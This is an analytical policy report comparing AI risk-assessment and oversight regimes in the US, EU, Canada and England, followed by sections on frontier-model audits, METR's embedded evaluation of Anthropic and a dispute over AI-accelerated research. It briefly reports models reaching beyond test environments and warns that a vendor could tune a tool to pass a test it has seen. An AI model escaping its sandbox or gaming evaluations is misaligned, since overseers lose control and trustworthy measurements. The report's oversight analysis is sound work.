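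OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, from traffic control to crime forecasting. One covers patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, so a federal clinic would probably have to presume that Tool A is high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition.

The "principal basis" test in M-25-21 resembles model influence in the FDA's draft guidance. Under the FDA's scheme, however, a use with low influence and serious consequences still has medium risk, whereas a use that fails the M-25-21 test is exempt from all the requirements, however serious the consequences.

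Before an agency deploys a high-impact system, it must complete an impact assessment that covers:

- the purpose of the system and its expected benefit compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data and whether they suit the purpose
- the potential impacts of using or not using the AI, including those on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with any planned safeguards
- when the agency will reassess the system, including after significant changes
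- costs and expected savings
- the findings of an independent reviewer
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk

The list sensibly includes the effects of not using AI, but it does not require a severity rating, a likelihood or a worst credible case. An assessment of Tool A could address every heading and mention that the tool may miss emergencies, without estimating how many it would miss or what would happen to those patients. Agencies must also test a system before deployment, and the tests should reflect the real-world outcomes the agencies expect. If the vendor keeps its model secret, the agency can send test cases to the service and examine the answers.

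The independent reviewer must work within the agency and must not have been involved in developing the system. This is a weak form of independence, because the memorandum does not exclude reviewers with a stake in deployment. If a vendor developed Tool A, for example, a manager who wants it running by spring could qualify. The reviewer identifies concerns and gaps but has no veto. The comments go into the file and to the official who accepts the risk. That official can still sign, but cannot later claim ignorance of the problem.

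OMB wants agencies to let trained officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level". Someone close to the work may understand it better than a department head, but may also be responsible for its success. The chief AI officer has a similar conflict, since OMB's memorandum gives that officer responsibility for both promoting AI and overseeing compliance.

That officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this responsibility, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid.

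Pilot projects are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should let people opt out when possible and apply the usual practices where practical. The exemption is justified because a clinic network could hardly measure how many of Tool A's mistakes its nurses catch without trying the tool somewhere. But the memorandum does not limit the number of patients or months, so a pilot could expose many people before anyone completes an assessment.

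M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish their impact assessments, so the public sees less than the official who signs off. Agencies must, however, publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, and summaries of waivers and of decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) repeats the requirement to report on waivers.

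### US banks

Bank supervisors describe good practice and leave most of the choices to the banks. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued SR 26-2, which replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if the bank's poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law.

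The amount of scrutiny depends on a model's "materiality", which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is what the model is for. A model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements generally counts as riskier than one that does not. For immaterial models, a bank may only need to keep a list and watch for changes that would make them material.

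Materiality is similar to decision consequence, but it mainly concerns consequences for the bank. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A model that wrongly refuses 1,000 small loans could seriously harm the applicants but cost the bank very little. Lending laws give applicants some protection, but a bank that followed only this guidance might rate the model as low-risk.

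The main form of review is "effective challenge", in which experts analyse a model critically and get it changed where necessary. They need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. M-25-21 does not require this standing, since its reviewer only has to comment.

The 2011 guidance said that the people who validate a model should generally have no stake in whether it passes. The new text is looser and says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, rather than on how the bank organises its risk department. This is reasonable, because a separate department that does not understand the model will find few of its faults. But an examiner may have to repeat much of a review to judge whether it was rigorous, whereas checking a reporting line takes minutes.

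SR 26-2 addresses shared failures better than M-25-21 does. It advises banks to assess their models together as well as individually, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions. It also calls for banks to validate products they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but if an urgent business need makes that impossible, they should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

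A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore applies when a bank estimates credit risk with a conventional statistical model but not when it uses a language model instead, even if a wrong answer leads to the same refused loan. The supervisors add that a bank's own risk management should determine how it controls such tools. Detailed rules would be hard to write for a technology that changes every few months, but some of the exclusion seems unnecessary, because clear limits on use and a review by objective experts would make sense for either kind of model.

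### The fundamental rights assessment in the EU

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organisations that use high-risk AI to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, not the company that built it. This requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so a public clinic network might have to assess Tool A.

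The deployer must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, which groups the use may affect and what harm it may do them. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. This comes closer to a hazard analysis than the list in M-25-21 does, because it connects a use to particular people, harms and responses. Like that list, it does not require a probability.

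The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft questionnaire for these assessments on 16 November 2026. The questions follow the structure of Article 27, and a draft explanatory notice explains who must do the assessment and when. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission has invited deployers to test the questionnaire on their own systems. The EU has postponed the start of this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet.

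Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The authority does not have to approve the assessment before the deployer starts using the system, and nobody independent has to review it. Deployers that are public authorities must also put a summary in an EU database, but entries on policing and migration go into a non-public section.

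A common template could still help the authority notice when many clinic networks rely on the same triage tool and so share the risk of a faulty update.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's directive on automated decisions requires more outside review and publication as the potential impact grows. The official in charge of the programme completes a questionnaire about the system, and the score places the system in one of four levels. These range from Level I, for decisions with little or no impact whose effects are brief and reversible, to Level IV, for decisions with very high impact whose effects are lasting and irreversible.

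As the directive stood after a revision in 2023, the level had these consequences:

| Level | Peer review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|
| I | None | No special approval |
| II | At least one qualified expert | No special approval |
| III | At least one qualified expert | The head of the department |
| IV | At least two qualified experts | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The experts can come from a university, another government body, a research organisation or a specialist company. The department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. Before the system goes into use, the department must publish the questionnaire results and, since 2023, the peer review or a plain summary of it.

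The programme's own staff answer the questions that determine how much review it gets. The tool also deducts 15% from a system's impact score if the system earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards. A benefits system with an impact score of 55% would normally be at level III, which starts just above 50%. The deduction lowers its score to about 47% and moves it to level II, where it no longer needs the department head's approval. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but the reviewer should then check that they work.

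### Clinical safety officers in England

England's health service has the rules that fit the clinic network best. Its standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy it. Under the 2018 editions, each side must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with suitable experience and knowledge of risk management. Each side also keeps a log of hazards and writes a safety case, a report setting out the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The standards are older than today's language models, but the health service also applies them to AI. In its 2025 guidance on software that writes notes during consultations, it tells organisations to comply with both.

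The division of labour suits Tool A because neither officer alone could trace the whole path from a wrong label to an injured patient. The vendor's officer could record that the tool misses 5% of urgent messages, while the network's officer would know that the routine queue takes three days and that two nurses are leaving. The guidance on the standards includes a risk matrix, which has all the problems of that method, but it has a separate top category for harm to several patients. The matrix would therefore distinguish a faulty update that kills three people from a single missed heart attack.

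A clinical safety officer is not an independent reviewer, because the organisation that wants the software pays the officer's salary. Professional registration may provide some protection, since the officer also answers to a regulator. The organisation's senior managers accept the remaining risk and authorise the deployment. The standards do not require anyone to publish a safety case, but the manufacturer must make its safety case available to the organisations that deploy the product.

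| Rules | Who writes the assessment | Who reviews it | Who accepts the risk | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies, M-25-21 | The agency | Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system | An official who signs the assessment | Inventory; summaries of waivers and of rebutted presumptions |
| US banks, SR 26-2 | Developers document and test the model; validators evaluate it | Objective experts with influence in the bank | Whoever the bank chooses | Nothing required |
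| EU, Article 27 | The deployer | Nobody required; the authority receives the results | The deployer | A summary, if the deployer is a public authority, with exceptions |
| Canada's directive | The official in charge of the programme | Qualified experts, from level II upwards | Department head at level III, Treasury Board at level IV | Questionnaire results and peer review |
| England, DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Manufacturer and health organisation, each with a clinical safety officer | No outside reviewer required | Senior managers | Nothing required |

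Canada comes closest to independent review, but the department still chooses its experts and may pay them. Unlike the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, none of these rules has an outside body assign and pay the reviewer.

### Late and incomplete assessments

Under a 2023 order by President Biden, US agencies assessed the risks that AI poses to critical infrastructure such as energy and water. In December 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that all the assessments described uses of AI but none fully evaluated the level of risk, because none measured both how bad a harm would be and how likely it was. Without both measurements, the agencies could not properly match safeguards to risks.

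The agencies pointed out that they had only 90 days. GAO considered the Department of Homeland Security's instructions a key cause, because they had not covered everything a risk assessment needs. The department had already improved its template by then, but the new version still did not fully cover likelihood, and the department agreed to GAO's recommendation to close the remaining gaps. A month later, President Trump revoked the order that had required the assessments. GAO's finding is still relevant to M-25-21 because the memorandum's list of contents also omits likelihood, although the memorandum covers agencies' own use of AI.

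Agencies have also been slow to assess their own systems. An earlier OMB policy, from March 2024, had similar requirements. According to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*, agencies identified 227 uses that affected people's rights or safety and received extensions of up to a year for 206 of them. They most often asked for more time to conduct independent evaluations, deal with emerging risks and complete impact assessments. M-25-21 replaced that policy and gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to comply.

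The new deadline had some effect. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that several agencies changed their inventories around that time, with some adding details about their safeguards and some removing the high-impact label from certain uses. FedScoop also reported that the Department of Homeland Security did not post its updated inventory until July.

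One of that department's high-impact systems is Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses. In January 2026, FedScoop found that officers were using the app although ICE had not completed its impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts. The deadline was more than two months away, so ICE may not have broken the rules. But an assessment is much less useful after deployment, when stopping the system would disrupt work that already depends on it.

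### Uses that agencies rule out

An agency does not need an impact assessment if it decides that a use is not high-impact. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About 12%, or roughly 430, are high-impact. For another 110, agencies rebutted the presumption that the use was high-impact.

In 2024, about 16% of uses fell into the comparable categories. Some of the drop since then is due to a change in what NASA reports. It began to include research projects, so it reported 425 uses, compared with 18 the year before, and only one of the 425 is high-impact. Without NASA, the government-wide share would be almost 14%. NASA told FedScoop that it had assessed all its uses and that most were far from operational because of the strict safety standards for human spaceflight.

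The 110 rebuttals are harder to judge. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies had argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She considers that definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all. Her test is easier to apply, but it would cover many more uses, including some where the AI hardly matters. Agencies would then have less time for more dangerous systems.

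#### The memo on hiring

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has since applied the test to hiring. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memo from OPM's director, advises agencies that four kinds of use are generally not high-impact:

- drafting job announcements, qualification requirements and interview questions
- supporting the evaluation of applicants, for example by screening and summarising résumés
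- checking a file for missing documents before a job offer
- analysing completed hiring in aggregate

The reasoning is that an official who independently reviews the evidence has a separate justification for the decision, so the AI output is not its principal basis. Starr, OPM's chief information officer, gives the practical reasons in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. He writes that hiring takes 87 days on average and that agencies were "overly cautious" in treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. He thinks the incentives are wrong because an employee who tries AI risks being accused of misuse, while others benefit from faster hiring.

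Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, that clear instructions help agencies. He is concerned that agencies can use a tool to summarise and recommend candidates without having to do an impact assessment, even though the tool would probably have a large influence on who gets the job.

The memo is stricter than this criticism suggests. Kupor warns that a person's approval is not enough by itself. The agency should treat the use as high-impact if officials merely ratify the AI's output, or if they repeat its reasons without checking the application. The memo also calls for enough sampling and quality checks to justify relying on the tool, particularly when a decision would eliminate an applicant.

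But meeting these conditions makes it harder to save time. If 500 people apply for a job and an official needs ten minutes to read each application, an independent review takes about 83 hours. AI that highlights the relevant lines might shorten this somewhat without replacing the official's judgement. If it cuts the time to five hours, the official has 36 seconds for each applicant and is probably relying on the AI's summary, even if the file records an independent review.

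The clinic network would face the same problem if it argued that, because nurses read every message, Tool A's label is not the principal basis for what happens to a patient. That argument is fairly good if the nurses catch 80% of the messages Tool A misses and poor if they catch 40%. The network can find out how many they catch only by testing, but the argument would exempt it from practices that include pre-deployment testing. A better rule would let an agency rebut the presumption only after measuring how often its staff detect the AI's mistakes.

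Agencies may also find it harder to keep up human review as they lose staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, October 2026) reports this assessment by an information technology official at the Department of Agriculture. One official's opinion does not show that agencies in general have given up on review, but an exemption based on human review should lapse if the reviewers leave.

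### The waiver clause at Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security has its own AI directive, which prohibits some uses, including improper large-scale surveillance. A new version took effect in September 2026. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the new version allows the chief AI officer to waive any requirement, including the prohibitions.

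Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology objects that the officer can grant waivers with no end date, without review by the privacy or civil rights offices, and without telling Congress or the public. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, replies that a competent officer could write a justification that explains away any conflict.

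The department does not seem to have publicly explained the clause. ICE told Wilkinson that its use of AI is subject to governance, documentation and reporting requirements. It also said it would check whether any AI in a new $125 million contract, for services that would let it monitor a million people, was consistent with the directive. This is only partly reassuring, because a waiver can make a use consistent with the directive.

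The clause's effect depends on which requirement the officer waives. An officer who waives one of the minimum practices in M-25-21, such as the impact assessment, still has to meet OMB's conditions, including the annual review and the public summary. But OMB attached those conditions only to its own minimum practices, and the prohibition on improper surveillance is in the department's directive, so a waiver of the prohibition might receive less scrutiny than a waiver of a training requirement. The department could correct this by applying OMB's conditions to every waiver.

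### Assessments that the public cannot read

In March 2026, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) and another group asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for records about its use of AI, including tools for screening chemicals. PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) reports that the EPA said it had found only its 2025 inventory and the final impact assessments of its high-impact tools. The agency withheld the assessments under the deliberative process privilege, which protects the advice and opinions that officials exchange before a decision. The groups appealed in September, arguing that the public has a right to know how tools it pays for affect its health, safety and rights.

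The EPA's position has some merit, since publication could make reviewers less candid, and under M-25-21 their comments are the main check on the official who signs. But an assessment also contains facts, such as what data the agency used and how the tool performed in tests, and the EPA could publish these while withholding the reviewer's comments. Canada requires departments to publish at least a summary of the peer review as well, which suggests that a government can publish more than the EPA has.

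Because the assessments are secret, outsiders have to rely on the inventories, which are incomplete. According to lawsuit records reported by Lawfare, ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, but the public inventory listed 23. The reporting rules allow some exceptions, so some of the omissions may not be violations. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* also found that in 90% of cases the Department of Homeland Security's 2024 inventory had no answers about adverse impacts, differences between demographic groups or appeals. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department and ICE still fall short of even the current administration's minimal standards.

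### Rewards for accepting risk

Procurement has an incentive problem similar to the one Starr complains about. Guidance on buying AI from the Department of the Interior (2026) suggests rewarding officials for "responsible risk acceptance" that speeds up the work, for example with recognition and bonuses. If officials refuse useful systems because they would be blamed for any failure, a reward could offset that incentive. But it would also give the person who signs the assessment a financial stake in approval.

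If the agency pays the bonus at launch, an official gains nothing by asking for another month of tests. Paying it a year later would help only a little with a system like Tool A, which may well cause no serious harm in its first year. The agency could instead reward officials for how well their predictions match later measurements, such as the number of missed messages that nurses catch. An official who rejects a bad system on good evidence should be eligible too.

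## Who does the assessment for the most capable AI models

Suppose the vendor of Tool A built it on a general-purpose language model from a large AI company. Three organisations then influence what happens to a patient's message. The AI company, the developer, trained the model, which other customers use to write software or summarise contracts. The vendor wrote the instructions that turn the model into a tool for sorting messages. The clinic network, the deployer, decides how many nurses read the routine queue.

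The developer cannot foresee every decision that the model's outputs will inform. For example, it may never learn that a clinic uses the model to sort messages, or that messages labelled "routine" wait three days there. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, can serve many purposes and that its full potential is still unclear. Outside assessors have the same problem because, as CDT points out, it is difficult to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings.

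The network knows its own queue but usually cannot see the model's training data, the developer's tests or what changed in an update. It can send the tool test messages and count the errors, but it cannot easily find out why the model made them or whether next month's version will make different ones.

### How developers and deployers divide responsibility

The law firm A&O Shearman expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability for AI under English law, with the law of negligence applying where no contract does. A developer might, for example, sell access to its model on condition that a qualified person checks any medical output, and the vendor might pass the same condition on to the network. If a nurse then overlooks a heart attack that Tool A has labelled "routine", both companies can cite the clause, even though it did not raise the nurses' catch rate.

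The patient has signed neither contract and might have to sue for negligence. A&O Shearman expects evidence and causation to be central to AI disputes. The patient might have to show whether the model, the vendor's instructions or the three-day queue caused the harm, and would need records from companies they have never dealt with.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised this arrangement in September 2026. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee's report, concludes that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who often have less power and fewer resources. The committee does not think deployers are in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm, and it wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

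The criticism is convincing for faults in the model itself. If the model mistakes heart attacks for indigestion, the developer can correct it once for every customer, while 60 clinic networks would each have to discover the fault for themselves. But the committee's own principle gives a different answer for other hazards:

| Hazard | Who can best prevent it |
|---|---|
| The model misreads vague descriptions of a heart attack | The developer |
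| The vendor's instructions limit flags to 3% of messages, even during an epidemic | The vendor |
| An update to the model changes which messages get a flag | The developer and the vendor, by testing it and giving notice |
| Nurses stop reading the routine queue | The network |

The committee calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers. Such a duty could cover the uses that a developer advertises or knows to be common, though it could hardly require the developer to examine every possible use. The government had two months to respond, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

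### The White House accord

In the United States, six companies have promised to let outsiders check their safeguards. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The six companies also agreed to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments.

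*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with a White House task force in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
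| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems found | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the people in the other three layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Several layers of assessment help only if they do not all miss the same faults. Suppose the people running the controls, the checking team and the auditor would each overlook 20% of serious faults. If their misses were independent, only 0.8% of those faults would get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the checking team and the auditor only read the first group's test results, the figure would stay close to 20%. The auditor should therefore run at least some tests of its own.

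The accord does not require this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer would still have kept its promise if the auditor agreed to examine only a few safeguards, or had helped design the ones it examined. The gaps Desai describes are real, though her company sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules on who can do the work.

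The auditors also have no date by which they must finish. A company could hire one in December, receive the first report two years later and still meet the deadline. Each company chooses its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

The government cannot enforce the accord either. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). In October, the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

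The White House AI task force may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). That body could define who counts as an independent auditor, but AI companies would be writing the rules for their own audits.

### Audits and incident reports under state law

Three states have laws that bind the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1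 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so damage to its reputation may be a stronger deterrent.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits do not begin until 2028. The audits under the White House accord could come a year earlier, though no court could order a company to undergo one.

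An audit can find a weak safeguard before anyone is hurt, while an incident report comes after the incident and depends on the company recognising it. But a yearly audit may describe a model that the developer has already replaced. The two duties work best together because a 72-hour incident report could cover the model people are using that week.

Neither duty would help the clinic network much. These laws focus on catastrophes, with thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A faulty update that led Tool A to hide messages about chest pain would probably not count as a critical safety incident. Even if it did, a report to a state government might not reach the clinics in time, so the network would need a contract clause requiring the vendor to warn it.

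### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic had brought in outside evaluators before the December deadlines. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the arrangement had begun with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

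Anthropic says it uses this arrangement because it wants to answer publicly for its safety decisions, but some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. METR can read this information and publish its own conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with four organisations, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

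| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic cannot veto them | Each publishes independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

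METR works at both companies, so it may notice when one of them has a safeguard that the other lacks. It could also make the same mistake at both. OpenAI also uses three other evaluators, which reduces that risk if their scopes overlap. If each examines a different subject, nobody will check METR's part.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has, and METR is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would pass the independence rules for financial auditors.

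His point about authority is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their findings. METR's first large assessment of Anthropic under this kind of access did have a small staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis.

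Two months after Gyges wrote in September, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic, which is some evidence that social ties have not silenced METR. This doesn't answer his point about authority, because METR could not make Anthropic act on the disagreement it published.

### The disagreement over how fast Anthropic's research is moving

Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports on its own models. The August 2026 edition covers February to July and rates four kinds of threat, all at "low" or below, according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One of the four is automated research, in which AI would do so much of the work of building new models that they would improve much faster, leaving people less time to find out what each one can do.

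Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for this risk. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The automation of research by AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

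The public version of the August report described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

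In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. It also criticises the public report for understating the acceleration, and suggests that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

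METR is right about the wording. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. A reader of the public report would have learned which side of the threshold Anthropic's best guess fell on, but not how close it was.

#### METR's own estimate

METR's main estimate of the acceleration is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers'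 models.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Research also involves choosing which problems to work on, so a doubling on well-specified tasks might not mean a doubling overall.

The disagreement may also be partly about the baseline for the factor of two. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that is right and progress has doubled, AI alone has raised the speed by a factor of about 1.8. In August, Anthropic was comparing its research with how fast it would go without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). On that comparison, "not yet by a factor of 2" could be true even if progress had doubled. But the threshold as Cotra summarises it concerns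 overall progress, so a doubling would meet the first condition even if AI alone had contributed a factor of only 1.8.

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She personally thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, which is a stronger claim than METR's "plausible". The range from 1.1 to 2.9 seems to justify METR's caution, at least for the July models.

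#### Anthropic's position

Anthropic changed its public position within days. In early November it said in its filing for a sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. The company attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than "what we have observed from current models". The two organisations now agree that the threshold applies, but Anthropic did not concede in the amended filing that the July models had crossed it.

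The difference does not clearly show that Anthropic skewed its August estimate out of self-interest. A low figure may reassure regulators, but a company about to sell shares might also want investors to know that its research is speeding up. Whatever the motive, having METR as an outside reviewer was useful because it could compare the public sentence with the private estimate behind it.

#### What Anthropic redacted

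The public cannot repeat that comparison in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, though they could still publish their main conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help a competitor do the same.

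METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. A second evaluator with the same access could interpret the evidence independently, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings.

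The UK government would have difficulty arranging an assessment of the most capable models without the developer's cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists statutory powers for access to models and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in the UK's approach.

### What remains for the deployer

These assessments mostly cover dangers that a model could pose wherever people use it, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or behaviour its developer did not intend. A model could get the lowest risk rating on all of these and still label a heart attack "routine".

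| Question for the clinic network | Would an assessment of the underlying model answer it? | Who has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help someone make a biological weapon? | Yes, if the assessor has enough access | The developer and its evaluators |
| Does the model follow the vendor's instructions? | Partly, because the assessor may not have seen them | The vendor |
| How many urgent messages does Tool A miss? | No | The vendor, and then the network on its own messages |
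| How many of these do the nurses catch? | No | The network |
| What happens to the other patients? | No | The network |

Developers can also overlook faults in their own safeguards. Anthropic disclosed in the August report that a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The network should therefore ask for test results even when the vendor says a safeguard exists.

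If the vendor advertises an audit, the network should ask what the auditor left out. Desai recommends that buyers find out who did the assessment, whether they had the right expertise and which safeguards they examined. An audit of only cyberattacks and weapons would be almost irrelevant to whether Tool A recognises sepsis.

The network could also require the vendor by contract to name the underlying model and give two weeks' notice before changing it. It could then keep 1,000 old urgent messages as a private test and run each new version on them before any nurse relies on it. If misses rose from 50 to 100, the network could refuse the update without knowing how the model works. The vendor should not see these messages, because it could adjust the tool to pass the test without making it better at recognising other emergencies.

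## How an assessment settles whether a system is deployed

The clinic network can refuse a bad update only if it has decided beforehand what it will accept. Once it has estimated the harm a tool could do, it can choose from five results.

| Result | What it could mean for the message tool |
|---|---|
| Approve | All clinics use Tool B as the vendor supplies it |
| Approve with conditions | All clinics use it, but a nurse must read the rest of the queue within a day |
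| Limit users or uses | Only two clinics use it, or it sorts only adults' messages |
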